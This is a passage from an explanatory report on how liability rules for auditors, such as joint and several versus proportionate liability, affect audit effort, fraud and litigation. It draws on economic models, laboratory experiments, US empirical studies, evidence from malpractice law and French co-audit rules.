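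*Credibility of Financial Reporting and Auditor Independence Under Alternative Legal Systems* (Yu, 2006) adopts several parts of Hillegeist's model. An audit can miss false accounts but never wrongly rejects true ones. The liability rule is represented by a multiplier on the auditor's share of the damages. The multiplier is 1 under pure proportionate liability, above 1 under a hybrid like the US Act, and high enough under joint and several liability to make the auditor pay all the damages. The audit failure rate is the share of favorable reports approved by the auditor that are false.

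The example above can also include the owner's choice of whether to lie. An owner with bad results gains 10 if false accounts pass the audit and loses 10 if the auditor catches them. In equilibrium, auditors must catch half of the false accounts, because no owner would lie if they caught more, and every owner with bad results would lie if they caught fewer. Auditors catch half by doing a careful audit half the time. They will mix careful and basic audits only if care saves them exactly the 6 it costs, and this condition determines how many accounts are false.

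| Rule | False accounts among those submitted | Audits that are careful | False accounts among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | 15% | 50% | 8.1% |
| Proportionate, auditor always pays half | 30% | 50% | 17.6% |
| Proportionate, auditor pays 80% or 20% depending on care | 12% | 50% | 6.4% |

With a fixed 50% share, the failure rate more than doubles even though auditors work as hard as before. Owners lie more often until careful audits are worth doing again. A researcher who measured only audit hours would see no effect from the rule change.

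By the same logic, a larger loss for owners who are caught can raise the failure rate. If owners lost 15 instead of 10, auditors would need to catch only 40% of false accounts to deter them, so the share of audits done carefully would fall to 25%. Under joint and several liability, 15% of submitted accounts would still be false, and the failure rate would rise from 8.1% to 9.6%. Real managers and auditors may not adjust to each other this precisely, which is one reason to test such models in a laboratory.

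### Judging ambiguous evidence

*Evidence of Fraud, Audit Risk and Audit Liability Regimes* (Patterson and Wright, 2003) studies fraud and auditing in two settings. In one, the audit produces conclusive evidence of fraud, and the auditor chooses only how much effort to make. A proportionate rule then reduces audit risk (the risk that the auditor misses a fraud) if the rule offers "large marginal liability relief", meaning that the auditor's liability falls steeply as its effort rises. The last row of the table above illustrates this effect.

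In the other setting, the evidence is inconclusive and the auditor must also decide what it means. Patterson and Wright found that proportionate liability loses its benefit here.

Reducing a careful auditor's share of the damages rewards it for looking, but could backfire by also making it cheaper to approve accounts that may be fraudulent. Suppose a careful auditor finds a payment nobody can explain and thinks there is a 20% chance of fraud. Refusing to approve the accounts would cost it 10 in future fees. Under joint and several liability, approving them means an expected payment of 20 in damages, so the auditor refuses. If its careful work has reduced its share to 20%, it expects to pay only 4, so it approves.

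A 20% suspicion is not actual knowledge, so the US Act's exception for knowing violations would not help here.

### When investors decide whether to sue

Investors sue only if they expect to recover more than the lawsuit costs them. Chan and Pae (1998), in *An Analysis of the Economic Consequences of the Proportionate Liability Rule*, modeled this decision together with the auditor's effort. In their model, replacing joint and several liability with proportionate liability can reduce audit effort, the probability of a lawsuit, the company's market price and the audit fee, and still increase social welfare.

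All of this can happen together if lawsuits cost enough. In one example, a company hires an auditor and sells its shares. The auditor chooses between a basic audit, which leaves a 20% chance that investors will lose 100, and a careful one, which costs 6 more and reduces the chance to 10%. After a loss the company is bankrupt, and investors decide whether to sue without knowing which audit they got. The court holds the auditor liable 80% of the time after a basic audit and 40% of the time after a careful one. A lawsuit costs each side 25, whoever wins. Under proportionate liability, the auditor's share is 20%.

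| | Joint and several | Proportionate |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Careful | Basic |
| Do investors sue after a loss? | Yes | No |
| Addition to the audit fee | 12.5 | 0 |
| Reduction in the share price | 8.5 | 20 |
| Total cost to the company's owner | 21 | 20 |

Under joint and several liability, investors expect to win 40 from a careful auditor, which is more than the 25 they spend on suing. The threat of a lawsuit makes the auditor careful. Under proportionate liability, they could expect to win at most 16, so they never sue and the auditor does only a basic audit.

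Leaving aside the cost of lawsuits, the careful audit is worthwhile because it costs 6 and prevents expected harm of 10. But auditors take care only if investors sue after losses, and those lawsuits cost 5 on average (a 10% chance of spending 50). Together, the audit and the lawsuits cost 11, which is more than the harm they prevent.

If a lawsuit cost each side 15 instead, the result would reverse. Investors would sue under both rules, because the proportionate award of 16 would still cover their costs. Under proportionate liability, the auditor would still do only a basic audit, because its share of the damages would be too small to justify a more careful one. The total cost would be 26 under proportionate liability and 19 under joint and several liability. In this example, proportionate liability therefore raises welfare only if it prevents expensive lawsuits.

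Investors break even under both rules because they pay less for shares when they expect larger losses or smaller awards. Economists call this price protection, and it means that the company's original owner bears the cost of a bad rule. In his dissertation, *Firm value, audit quality, and social welfare*, Pae (1996) asked why society would let investors bring costly lawsuits if they can protect themselves through the price. He answered that lawsuits discipline auditors whose effort nobody can see. By hiring an auditor that investors can sue, a company credibly commits to a proper audit.

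### Fees, client acceptance and the client's own controls

More liability may not lead auditors to reject more clients. Auditors have long argued that heavy liability would make them turn away risky companies, which would then struggle to raise money, but Laux and Newman point out in *Auditor Liability and Client Acceptance Decisions* that the fee can adjust. A company may be willing to pay an auditor more for the extra risk, because having an auditor lets it raise capital more cheaply.

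Higher liability can also affect investment by companies that do get an auditor. *Auditors' Liability, Investments and Capital Markets*, by Deng and Shibano, models companies that know more about their prospects than investors do. In the model, more auditor liability reduces audit failures and the cost of capital for new projects, but also reduces profitable new investment.

How damages are divided between auditor and client can affect the client's internal controls, the procedures it uses to prevent and catch errors. In *The Impact of Damage Apportionment on Internal Control System Quality*, Schrank (2021) found that shifting liability from the auditor to the client can improve the audit but weaken these controls. In his model, assigning all the damages to the auditor leads to an efficient combination of audit quality and internal controls.

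Feess and Nell reached a related result by combining full auditor liability with insurance and the reward for finding false statements described earlier. If the best level of auditing missed 30% of false statements and each miss cost investors 100, the auditor would owe 100 for a miss. Insurance would cover about 43 of that, and the manager would pay the auditor about 43 for each false statement it caught. A miss would therefore cost the auditor 100, made up of 57 in damages and 43 in lost reward. A manager who made a false statement would have a 70% chance of paying 43, for an expected payment of 30, which equals the expected harm to investors.

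Both results support making the auditor liable for everything, but they assume that the money to pay the damages is there.

### Audit decisions in the laboratory

Experimenters can change a liability rule while holding everything else constant, which is rarely possible with real audits. Dopuch, King and Schatzberg (1994) studied rules for sharing damages this way in *An Experimental Investigation of Alternative Damage-Sharing Liability Regimes with an Auditing Perspective*. Dopuch, Ingberman and King (1997) studied bargaining with several defendants under joint and several and proportionate liability in *An experimental investigation of multi-defendant bargaining*. According to *Uncertain Litigation Cost and Seller Behavior* (Zhang, Church and Ackert, 1998), these and related experiments changed the expected cost of litigation while holding the cost of audit work constant, and showed that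 the legal system can have important effects on efficiency.

Zhang and colleagues kept the liability rule fixed and changed the cost of careful work to test whether people could judge their expected litigation costs. They ran 12 sessions, each with six business and economics students. For 30 periods, the students offered to investigate a project for a computerized buyer, which lost $10 if it invested in a bad one. High effort reduced the chance of mistaking a bad project for a good one from 60% to 40%, and the chance of being accountable for the buyer's loss from 90% to 40%.

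In half of the sessions, each side paid its own arbitration costs, as in the United States, and in the other half the loser paid both sides' costs, as in Britain.

| Who pays arbitration costs | Expected litigation cost saved by high effort | Extra cost of high effort | How often students chose high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side | $1.29 | $1 | Slightly over half the time |
| Each side | $1.29 | $2 or $3 | Slightly under a third |
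| Loser | $1.90 | $1 | Slightly under half |
| Loser | $1.90 | $2 | Slightly under half |
| Loser | $1.90 | $3 | Under 10% |

A student who minimized costs would have chosen high effort whenever it cost $1 extra and never otherwise. The students responded to incentives only loosely. When the loser paid, they chose high effort about equally often whether it saved them 90 cents overall or cost them 10 cents, and only a much larger difference changed their behavior.

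If the students had owed only half the buyer's loss when the loser paid, high effort would have cost them $1 and saved them 95 cents in litigation costs. Theory predicts that they would all have stopped working hard, but their actual choices suggest that changing the liability rule would have a smaller and less predictable effect. The students did not have to cover losses from their own money, though, which may have weakened their reason to take care.

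The students also struggled to settle. Among those who knew they were accountable, only 26% of offers matched the theory when each side paid its own legal costs, and 37% did when the loser paid. Many students said they relied on past experience. An audit firm has far more expertise than a student, but major lawsuits are so rare that it gets less practice estimating their cost than the students got in 30 periods.

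High liability may make it harder for auditors to assess the risk of fraud. In experiments by Robert Bloomfield, people acting as auditors had particular trouble assessing this risk when they faced high legal liability and the client had strong internal controls. His results suggest that models which assume accurate risk assessment will predict poorly in such cases, including when an auditor faces joint and several liability for a large client with good controls.

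Zhang and colleagues gave every client the same risk. *The Impact of Legal Liability Regimes and Differential Client Risk* (Gramling, Schatzberg and colleagues, 1998) examines which clients auditors accept, how much auditors charge and how hard they work when clients differ in risk.

### An experiment with insolvent parties

Garcia, Jacob and Lambert (2021) tested the predictions about insolvency more directly in *Efficiency of sharing liability rules*, though they modelled polluters instead of auditors. They recruited 240 students in Strasbourg and gave the two members of each pair different amounts of money. In each of 20 periods, both chose how much to invest in reducing a shared harm. Each was strictly liable for half of the harm, under either joint and several or proportionate liability. The instructions did not mention pollution. The best investment for society was 13.0 each.

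| Assets | Rule | Richer player, predicted | Richer player, actual | Poorer player, predicted | Poorer player, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 20 | Joint and several | 19.6 | 15.9 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 120 and 20 | Proportionate | 16.1 | 15.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 120 and 55 | Joint and several | 10.7 | 13.1 | 10.7 | 9.0 |
| 120 and 55 | Proportionate | 10.7 | 12.6 | 10.7 | 7.8 |
| 80 and 20 | Joint and several | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
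| 80 and 20 | Proportionate | 0 | 3.4 | 0 | 1.4 |

Players with too little money to pay their share invested little, as Kornhauser and Revesz's theory predicts. But when only one player was solvent, that player did not invest noticeably more under joint and several liability than under proportionate liability. The theory also predicted higher social welfare under joint and several liability in this case, but Garcia and colleagues found that it was lower.

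This result probably arose because individual choices varied much more under joint and several liability. The standard deviation of the richer player's investment was 6.2, compared with 3.2 under proportionate liability. Each extra unit of investment cost more and prevented less harm than the one before, so very high and very low choices were both wasteful. The average investments do not explain the result, because they were higher under joint and several liability and would have reduced the harm to about 75, compared with 98 under proportionate liability.

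The experiment suggests that joint and several liability may make auditors behave erratically when the amount they owe depends on whether another party is insolvent. It is weaker evidence about their average level of care, because the investments in the experiment reduced the size of the harm, whereas many audit checks reduce its probability.

### The temptation to approve false accounts

Yu's experiment distinguishes an auditor that misses a problem from one that finds it and approves the accounts anyway. It has six sessions, one for each combination of three sharing rules and two liability standards. In each session, ten students act as managers and ten as auditors. The manager chooses an investment and reports the result. The auditor chooses its effort, sees a signal and decides whether to approve the report. Yu wrote that preliminary results generally supported the model's predictions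 but gave no figures.

Under these payoffs, a careful auditor that discovers a lie loses the client if it refuses to approve the report. If it approves, it gets a side payment of 2,800 and has a 40% chance of keeping future business worth 6,000, but there is a 60% chance that the company fails and investors sue for 14,500. If they sue, the auditor has a 75% chance of being liable under the stricter standard.

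If the auditor must pay the full damages, approving the report leaves it 1,325 worse off on average than refusing. If it pays only 60% of them, approving leaves it 1,285 better off. This difference is a good argument for the US Act keeping joint and several liability for knowing violations. But full liability is not enough to deter the auditor if courts rarely discover what it knew. Under Yu's more lenient standard, the chance of liability is 40%, and approving leaves the auditor 1,720 better off on average, even if it must pay in full.

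### Which assumptions explain the disagreement

The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what a careful auditor pays and who else responds to the rule.

| Assumption | Predicted effect of moving to proportionate liability |
|---|---|
| Careful auditors owe nothing, and the client cannot pay its share | Less checking |
| Careful auditors may still be liable, but for a much smaller share | More checking, or fewer false accounts if clients respond |
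| The auditor's share is the same however hard it works, and clients respond | More false accounts, possibly with no change in checking |
| Auditors must also interpret ambiguous evidence | Any benefit from rewarding effort may disappear |
| Lawsuits are expensive compared with what investors can recover | Less checking, but possibly lower total costs |

The argument that proportionate liability improves audits depends heavily on careful auditors getting a much smaller share of the liability. Care could reduce an auditor's share under the US Act, but there have been so few verdicts that an auditor planning its work cannot know by how much. Auditors also constantly have to interpret ambiguous evidence, which may remove the benefit.

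Chan and Pae accept that auditors may work less hard, which makes their argument more robust. It applies best to weak or small claims, where legal costs take up much of the award. It is less convincing for a fraud that costs investors billions, because even a small share of the loss can justify a lawsuit. In such cases, proportionate liability may reduce the auditor's incentive to check without saving much on litigation.

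## What happened when liability rules changed

The 1995 Act let researchers test these predictions on real audits. They could not observe how hard auditors worked, so they looked at indirect signs, such as how often auditors warned that a client might fail and how freely companies estimated their own profits. After 1995, auditors gave fewer warnings and companies estimated profits more freely, as critics of the Act had feared. But Congress and the Supreme Court had changed several other rules at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the new way of dividing damages contributed.

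### Audits before and after the Act

An auditor that seriously doubts whether a client can stay in business for another year must say so in its report, in a warning called a going-concern opinion. *Bankruptcies, audit reports, and the Reform Act* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2001) examined the last audit reports of 383 companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 1998. Auditors were less likely to have given this warning after the Reform Act than before it, after adjusting for each company's size, financial stress and record of default.

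A later study, Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama's *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments* (2006), found the same pattern among 694 companies that went bankrupt from 1991 to 2001. The drop was sharpest at the Big 6, then the six largest audit firms.

An auditor that leaves out a warning may have checked just as much but become more willing to give the client the benefit of the doubt. Geiger (2001), in *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation*, reports that warnings became rarer at companies with low financial stress, where auditors had more leeway. That looks more like a change in judgment than in effort, and it fits Patterson and Wright's concern about how auditors treat ambiguous evidence.

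Samples of bankrupt companies also leave out false alarms, because every company in them failed. If auditors also warned fewer healthy companies, their reports might have raised fewer false alarms while missing more bankruptcies. Warnings are an unreliable measure even in normal times, since going-concern opinions precede only about half of all bankruptcies, according to *There's No Place Like Home*.

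The timing also gives reason to doubt that the new sharing rule caused the whole change. *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002) covers 1,871 companies under financial stress. Auditors issued warnings to these companies less often in 1996–97 than in 1992–93, and less often again in 1999–2000, though the Act was already in force in 1996. Either auditors took years to adjust to it, or something else was also making them less cautious.

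The second sign concerns accruals, the parts of reported profit that depend on estimates instead of cash. Suppose a company sells goods for 100 on credit and expects customers to default on 10. If its managers lower that estimate to 5, reported profit rises by 5 even though no more cash has come in. Researchers estimate how large a company's accruals would normally be and treat the rest as discretionary.

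Lee and Mande (2003), in *The Effect of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995*, compared discretionary accruals at 2,600 companies in the three years before and after the Act. Profit-increasing accruals rose among clients of the Big 6 but not among clients of smaller audit firms.

Comparing the Big 6 with smaller audit firms rules out causes that affected all companies equally. The Big 6 were also the most able to pay damages, so they had the most to gain from the end of joint and several liability. But they would also have gained the most from any rule that made lawsuits harder to win. Higher accruals may reflect bolder managers as well as more lenient auditors. In the earlier model of owners who choose whether to lie, false accounts became more common even though auditors worked as hard as before.

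Warnings later became more common again without any change in how courts divided damages. *Recent Changes in the Association between Bankruptcies and Prior Audit Opinions* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2005) studied 226 stressed companies that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003, and found that auditors were more likely to warn after December 2001, when Enron failed. Politicians and journalists were scrutinizing auditors at the time, and in 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the PCAOB to inspect their work.

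In *The Irrational Auditor and Irrational Liability*, Pritchard (2005) argues that reputation, regulation and litigation all encourage good audits, and that litigation matters less once regulators are watching closely. The rise in warnings is consistent with his view, although auditors may also have feared more lawsuits after Enron.

### Why the sharing rule is hard to isolate

The year before the Act, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Central Bank v. First Interstate Bank* ended investors' claims against those who only aided a fraud. Investors then had to show that the auditor itself had committed the fraud, which is difficult because auditors rarely lead one. The Act also required investors to supply detailed facts suggesting intent or recklessness before they could see the auditor's internal documents.

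When a new sharing rule and stricter pleading rules take effect together, a researcher who sees only that auditors became less cautious cannot tell which change was responsible. Suppose an auditor faces a claim with a 20% chance of success and would have to pay $90 million if it lost, so its expected payment is $18 million. If the sharing rule alone cuts what it would owe to $30 million, the expected payment falls to $6 million. If the pleading rules alone halve the claim's chance of success, it falls to $9 million. With both changes, it falls to $3 million.

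Researchers often solve such problems by comparing places where a rule changed with places where it did not. They could not do that here because the Act applied to the whole country at once. The other legal changes are easier to study because federal appeals courts in different regions, called circuits, applied them differently.

Park's *Auditor Settlements of Securities Class Actions* (2017) used some of these differences to study 554 class actions, filed from 1996 to 2007, over alleged misstatements that led companies to correct their accounts. Where the law was narrower, investors were modestly less likely to sue the auditor, and cases against auditors were modestly less likely to settle. But the legal standard did not affect how much auditors paid when they settled. Park's explanation is that judges tend to read narrow rules broadly when the alleged fraud is large. If he is right, auditors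 may have had less protection in the biggest cases than the wording of the law suggested.

*The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability* (Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, 2020) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. It identifies 540 auditor defendants in federal class actions filed between 1996 and mid-2016.

| Years in which investors filed | Resolved cases in which the auditor paid | Auditors' share of all settlement money |
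|---|---|---|
| 1996–98 | 77% | 17% |
| 1999–2001 | 70% | 7% |
| 2002–04 | 60% | 6% |
| 2005–07 | 54% | 7% |
| 2008–10 | 35% | 5% |
| 2011–13 | 38% | 5% |

The last column covers only cases where the auditor's payment is known. All of them came after the Act, so the decline cannot simply reflect a change from before the new sharing rule to after it.

Better audits do not seem to explain all of it either. Honigsberg and colleagues looked at severe restatements, which are corrections to a company's past accounts that reduce its net income by at least 10%. After 2011, investors were about 2 percentage points less likely to sue the auditor following one of these restatements. That is a large drop, since investors sued the auditor after only about 2% of severe restatements over the whole period from 2002 to 2016.

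They then tested the effects of two Supreme Court rulings. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Court held that the evidence at the start of a case must make intent at least as plausible as any innocent explanation. This should have helped auditors in the Second and Third Circuits, which had been lenient toward investors, and hurt them in the Ninth and Eleventh, which had been strict.

The test can be hard to meet when the defendant is a gatekeeper. The lender Doral Financial overstated its income by about $920 million, but a court dismissed the claim against its auditor, PwC, because the court found it more plausible that Doral had fooled PwC too. A gatekeeper can usually offer this explanation, since its job is to catch people who are trying to deceive it.

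In 2011, *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* limited liability for a false statement to whoever had ultimate authority over it. The Fourth and Ninth Circuits had previously allowed claims against auditors who took a substantial part in preparing a client's false statements. Plaintiffs made such claims in more than half of the cases against auditors in those circuits in the five years before *Janus*, and in none afterward.

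For each ruling, the researchers used only lawsuits that investors had already filed when the Court ruled, so that lawyers could not have chosen their cases to suit the new law. They compared the outcomes of cases decided before and after the ruling, in affected circuits and elsewhere. After *Janus*, courts in the Fourth and Ninth Circuits dismissed more claims against auditors, and auditors there paid less, both in dollars and relative to other defendants. After *Tellabs*, dismissals did not change significantly. Settlements fell in the Second and Third Circuits, but that result was no longer significant when the Second Circuit was excluded.

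Honigsberg and colleagues call the evidence on *Janus* strong. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is uncertain because the sample contained fewer than 60 cases, about a quarter of them in the two affected circuits. Neither ruling changed how courts divide damages. Comparing audits from the early 1990s with audits after 2011 would therefore mix the effects of the 1995 sharing rule with those of several later restrictions on lawsuits.

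These studies measure court outcomes and don't show whether auditors checked more. UCLA Anderson Review describes research on more than 1,500 securities lawsuits from 1996 to 2016. When investors sued one client of an audit office, the office's other clients began to report more conservatively, while similar companies with different auditors barely changed. Lawsuits therefore seem to affect how auditors treat their other clients. But conservative accounts are not always more accurate, and an auditor can insist on a cautious estimate without examining the evidence any more closely.

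### When more of the liability falls on the client

A state-law rule provides a closer test of how liability should be divided, although it concerns an auditor and its client rather than several gatekeepers. Suppose an employee steals $10 million from a company that carelessly ignored its own controls, and the auditor carelessly fails to notice. Leaving aside the thief's share, a jury would assign 60% of the fault to the auditor and 40% to the company.

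Under the audit interference rule, the auditor can blame the company's carelessness only if that carelessness interfered with the audit. If it did not, the auditor pays the full $10 million. In a state without the rule, the auditor pays $6 million and the company bears the other $4 million. In most states, a company that was more than half at fault would recover nothing.

Bicks and Hoff (2012), in *Defending Audit-Malpractice Cases*, trace the audit interference rule to a 1939 New York decision. Any negligence by the client then defeated its whole claim, so a careless auditor could escape liability if its client had been even slightly careless. Most states now reduce the client's damages in proportion to its fault instead. Most courts that have considered the audit interference rule in those states have rejected it. Bicks and Hoff, who have defended PwC in such a case, argue that the rule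 gives clients less reason to look after their own affairs. A few states, including Illinois and Oklahoma, have kept the rule because they see catching the results of a client's carelessness as part of an auditor's job.

Mayberry, Park and Zhang (2024), in *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality*, studied what happened when states adopted or rejected the rule. They treated these decisions as moving liability between auditors and clients without changing the total. Using data from 2000 to 2015, they compared changes in states that switched with changes over the same period in states that did not.

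When states rejected the rule, the client's share of the liability increased. Afterward, companies were less likely to restate their accounts, and audit fees rose. The drop in restatements was greater among large companies and those with a higher risk of litigation.

Fees rose even though rejecting the rule reduced the auditor's risk, which by itself should have lowered them. Mayberry and colleagues conclude that clients with more to lose paid for more assurance, and a statistical analysis of the path from liability to fees to restatements supports this explanation. The client's stronger incentive to get its accounts right seems to have outweighed the auditor's weaker incentive.

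According to a 2025 summary of the study by Temple University's Fox School, restatements did not change significantly when states went the other way and adopted joint and several liability, which made auditors liable for more. If the client's incentives always outweighed the auditor's, accounts should have become worse. The effect may have been too small to detect, or more careful auditors may have made up for less careful clients.

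Restatements are also an imperfect measure. A company restates only if someone discovers the error, and some companies are more likely than others to make errors. *On Controlling for Misstatement Risk* warns that this risk distorts nearly all research that uses restatements to judge audits, and that one recent method of correcting for it can itself introduce bias.

Even if the result is right, it supports shifting liability to a client only when the client expects to be able to pay, because otherwise the client has no reason to buy a better audit.

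### Limits on joint liability in other fields

Many US states have restricted joint and several liability for ordinary accidents and medical negligence. They did so at different times, and courts later struck down some of the new laws, so researchers can make much cleaner comparisons than the 1995 Act allows.

Currie and MacLeod studied US births from 1989 to 2001 in *First Do No Harm?* (2006; final version published 2008). They examined laws that made a defendant liable for the whole loss only if it bore at least half of the responsibility, and compared them with caps on damages for pain and suffering.

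| Outcome | Limit on joint and several liability | Cap on damages for pain and suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Caesarean sections | Down about 7% | Up about 5% |
| Preventable complications | Down 13% | Up 6% |
| Complications doctors can rarely prevent | No effect | No effect |
| Low Apgar scores, a measure of a newborn's condition | No effect | No effect |

The two reforms had opposite effects, although supporters of both hoped to relieve doctors of excessive liability. Currie and MacLeod explain this by distinguishing how much doctors pay from how closely the payment depends on their own care. Suppose a doctor's mistake leads to damages of 100, and the hospital ends up paying 40 because it is easier to collect from. Avoiding the mistake then saves the doctor only 60, compared with 100 if everyone pays for their own mistakes. A cap on damages, by contrast, reduces the amount a doctor saves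 by avoiding a mistake.

In principle, contribution should already have made each party pay its own share. This explanation therefore depends on contribution being slow, expensive or incomplete in practice. It also depends on losses that insurance does not cover, such as time and damage to reputation, because insurers usually paid the damages and did not charge careful doctors lower premiums.

The timing of the changes supports a causal effect. Preventable complications did not change in the year before a new limit took effect, so the laws were probably not a response to existing trends. Complications did rise in the year before courts struck a limit down, but this is consistent with a causal effect if doctors expected the ruling, because it would also apply to treatment given before it.

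Other studies of childbirth found similar results. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes Iizuka's study of hospital records from 1994 to 2007, which found fewer preventable complications after states reformed joint and several liability. *What's the Rush?*, an analysis of 665,491 early-term births, found that doctors were less likely to induce labor early without a medical reason in states with proportionate liability.

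The evidence on fatal accidents is more mixed. *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) used US death certificates from 1981 to 2004, excluding car accidents and illegal drug overdoses. It found significantly fewer accidental deaths after states limited joint and several liability, mainly among young children and the elderly. The effect grew over time and did not appear before the laws changed. It was no larger for deaths in hospitals, which suggests that people prevented more accidents rather than treated victims better.

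An earlier study by Rubin and Shepherd found no significant effect on accidental deaths. Carvell and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their decisions to treat overdoses separately, because these rarely lead to lawsuits, and to let each state's death rate follow its own trend. Both decisions are reasonable, but the result evidently depends on them.

These findings are the best evidence that proportionate liability can make people more careful, but they do not transfer easily to auditors. In a delivery room, the doctor is often the person best able to prevent the harm, and the hospital has the most money to pay damages. Limiting joint liability made doctors bear more of the liability for their own work. In a securities fraud, the company is the main wrongdoer and the auditor is the defendant who can pay. The same reform mostly relieves the auditor of the company's share of the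 damages, and liability does little to deter a company that is already bankrupt.

The 50% threshold in the state laws also affects incentives. If damages are 100, a hospital with 49% of the responsibility would pay 49, while one with 51% could have to pay all 100. This gives the hospital a strong reason to avoid being the party most at fault. An auditor with 20% of the responsibility is so far below the threshold that it would have little such incentive.

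The model in Carvell and colleagues also suggests that the effect of a reform depends on how the parties' precautions interact. Limiting joint liability can lead to efficient care when courts cannot observe care perfectly and each party's carelessness adds a separate amount of harm. But it leads to too little care when one party's care can replace another's, as when a contractor supervises a subcontractor. Two gatekeepers who examine the same accounts are in much the same position.

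## Joint liability of French co-auditors

French law has required listed companies to appoint two auditors since 1966. The requirement now also covers companies that must publish consolidated accounts, which combine the results of a parent company and its subsidiaries. H3C's *Le co-commissariat aux comptes* (2022) explains that the auditors must belong to separate firms with no directors, network or financial ties in common. H3C was the French audit regulator until H2A replaced it in 2024. The firms divide the work and normally give one opinion. H2A's *Rapport de suivi du marché 2025* (2025) describes the arrangement as two separate appointments for a single assignment.

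Each French co-auditor gives an opinion on the accounts as a whole, even though that opinion rests partly on tests it did not perform. A US lead auditor, by contrast, can sometimes divide responsibility with another firm and say so in its report. Whether a French co-auditor pays for the other's mistakes depends largely on how well it reviewed the other's work.

### From separate risk assessments to one opinion

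*NEP-100. Audit des comptes réalisé par plusieurs commissaires aux comptes* (2023), a professional standard published by the CNCC, the national auditors' body, sets out what each firm must do. Working separately, each firm must first study the company, assess the risk of significant errors in its accounts and decide how large an error would have to be to matter. The firms then compare their conclusions, agree on an audit plan and divide the tests between them.

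Co-auditors must divide the work so that both hours and expertise are balanced. The regulator, H3C, presumes that a split of hours and fees within 60/40 is balanced and that one beyond 70/30 is not, although it also considers the experience of the two teams (*Joint audit in France*, 2022). One firm cannot do nearly all of the audit and leave the other only to review it.

Denmark's experience suggests that joint liability alone does not lead auditors to divide the work evenly. From 1930 to 2005, Danish law required listed companies to have two auditors and made both liable, but did not specify how they should share the work. H3C's note quotes the researcher Oliver Marnet on a 2008 study by Thinggaard and Kiertzner, which found that one firm received more than 80% of the fees in over half of the audits surveyed. A firm that receives less than a fifth of the fees is poorly placed to challenge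 the other firm's work, though such a split does not prove that the audits were bad.

French co-auditors must also regularly change how they divide the work during their appointment, which usually lasts six years. A firm that tests inventories this year may hand that work to its co-auditor later. This gives the firm an extra reason to test them properly, because the co-auditor may discover anything it missed.

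Once the tests are under way, each firm reviews the other's work, a step known as cross-review. NEP 100 requires the reviewing firm to judge whether its co-auditor did the agreed tests, gathered enough suitable evidence and reached relevant and consistent conclusions. If it is not satisfied, it must decide whether the audit needs more tests and discuss them with its co-auditor.

A firm cannot substitute trust in a competent colleague for a review of the co-auditor's work. H3C's *Foire aux questions sur l'exercice du co-commissariat aux comptes* (2022) states that conversations and meetings are not enough, even if the auditor knows the company well, gets on with the other auditor and attends the closing meetings with management. By the end of the review, the auditor must find the other's work convincing or carry out whatever further work is needed to form an opinion.

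At the end of the audit, each firm checks for itself that the accounts make sense as a whole, and keeps its own file showing how it assessed the other firm's work. Both firms sign the report. If they disagree about the accounts, they must say so in the report.

### When a co-auditor owes the whole loss

French auditors are liable for their own faults. This rule was in Article L. 822-17 of the Commercial Code until *Ordonnance n° 2023-1142 du 6 décembre 2023* (2023) renumbered it L. 821-37. Under the earlier wording, translated in French Business Law's *Article L822-17*, auditors are liable to the company and to third parties for harm caused by their faults and negligence. They are not liable for offences by the company's managers unless they knew about an offence and failed to report it. A claimant must therefore show that the auditor was at fault, that the claimant suffered a loss and that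 the fault caused it.

A joint signature does not automatically make either firm liable. H3C explains that the law treats co-auditors as holding the same opinion unless their report states a disagreement. A court could therefore find that each committed the same fault. If both faults contributed to the damage, the victim may claim full compensation from either firm.

H3C's French text calls this *solidarité*. French courts usually speak of liability *in solidum* when separate faults contribute to the same damage, but under both terms the victim can collect the whole loss from one party. H3C's English version confusingly calls this "several liability", which usually means proportionate liability.

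In a disciplinary case in December 2023, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, rejected a broad version of the argument that failed tests were the other co-auditor's job. According to H2A's *Vademecum Commission des sanctions* (2026), the court held that a co-auditor who signs the report cannot disregard the other's checks. It must perform its own tests properly and assess whether the other's tests support a sufficiently reliable opinion.

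The same failure could support a civil claim, although this was not a ruling on damages. HCJP's *Appendices to the Report on Investors' Compensation for False Information* (2025), by a Paris committee on financial law, explains that French civil judges may find fault in any violation of the law, and also in conduct that falls below a more general standard. A firm that ignored NEP 100 would struggle to argue that it had been careful.

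Suppose firm B tested the inventories badly and firm A was supposed to review the tests. These rules would probably apply to firm A as follows.

| What firm A did | Is firm A at fault? | What investors could claim from firm A |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the tests properly and had no reason to doubt them | No | Nothing |
| Noticed that the evidence was inadequate but signed anyway | Yes | The whole loss, if more work would have prevented it |
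| Skipped a review that would have revealed the problem | Yes | The whole loss |
| Skipped a review that would have revealed nothing | Yes | Nothing, because the fault did not cause the loss |

A firm can therefore use the division of work as a defense only if it also did its review. The rule in the last row is more favorable to gatekeepers than the US rule in the WorldCom case, where underwriters could not escape liability by arguing that a proper investigation would have found nothing. Under French law, the claimant has to show that the auditor's fault contributed to the loss.

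A claim can fail for lack of causation even when an auditor's work was poor. RF Comptable's *Mythes et réalités des métiers de l'audit* (2024) describes a judgment in which the court did not accept that the auditors' failing had caused the company's loss. The company had direct access to its own ratios of revenue to payroll but had never used them to change how it managed its staff.

A firm that pays the whole loss can recover its partner's share from the partner. H3C gives no formula for dividing the payment, but French courts generally consider how serious each party's fault was. Firm B, which did the bad tests, would normally bear more of the loss than firm A, which failed to notice.

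### Withholding an opinion

Co-auditors also need to know whether they could be liable for refusing to certify accounts. The Cour de cassation (2014), France's highest court for civil cases, considered a claim by two property companies against KPMG and two individual auditors. The auditors had temporarily refused to certify the companies' 2005 accounts because they doubted that a sale of social housing within the group was legal. If a court had cancelled the sale, the accounts would have been wrong.

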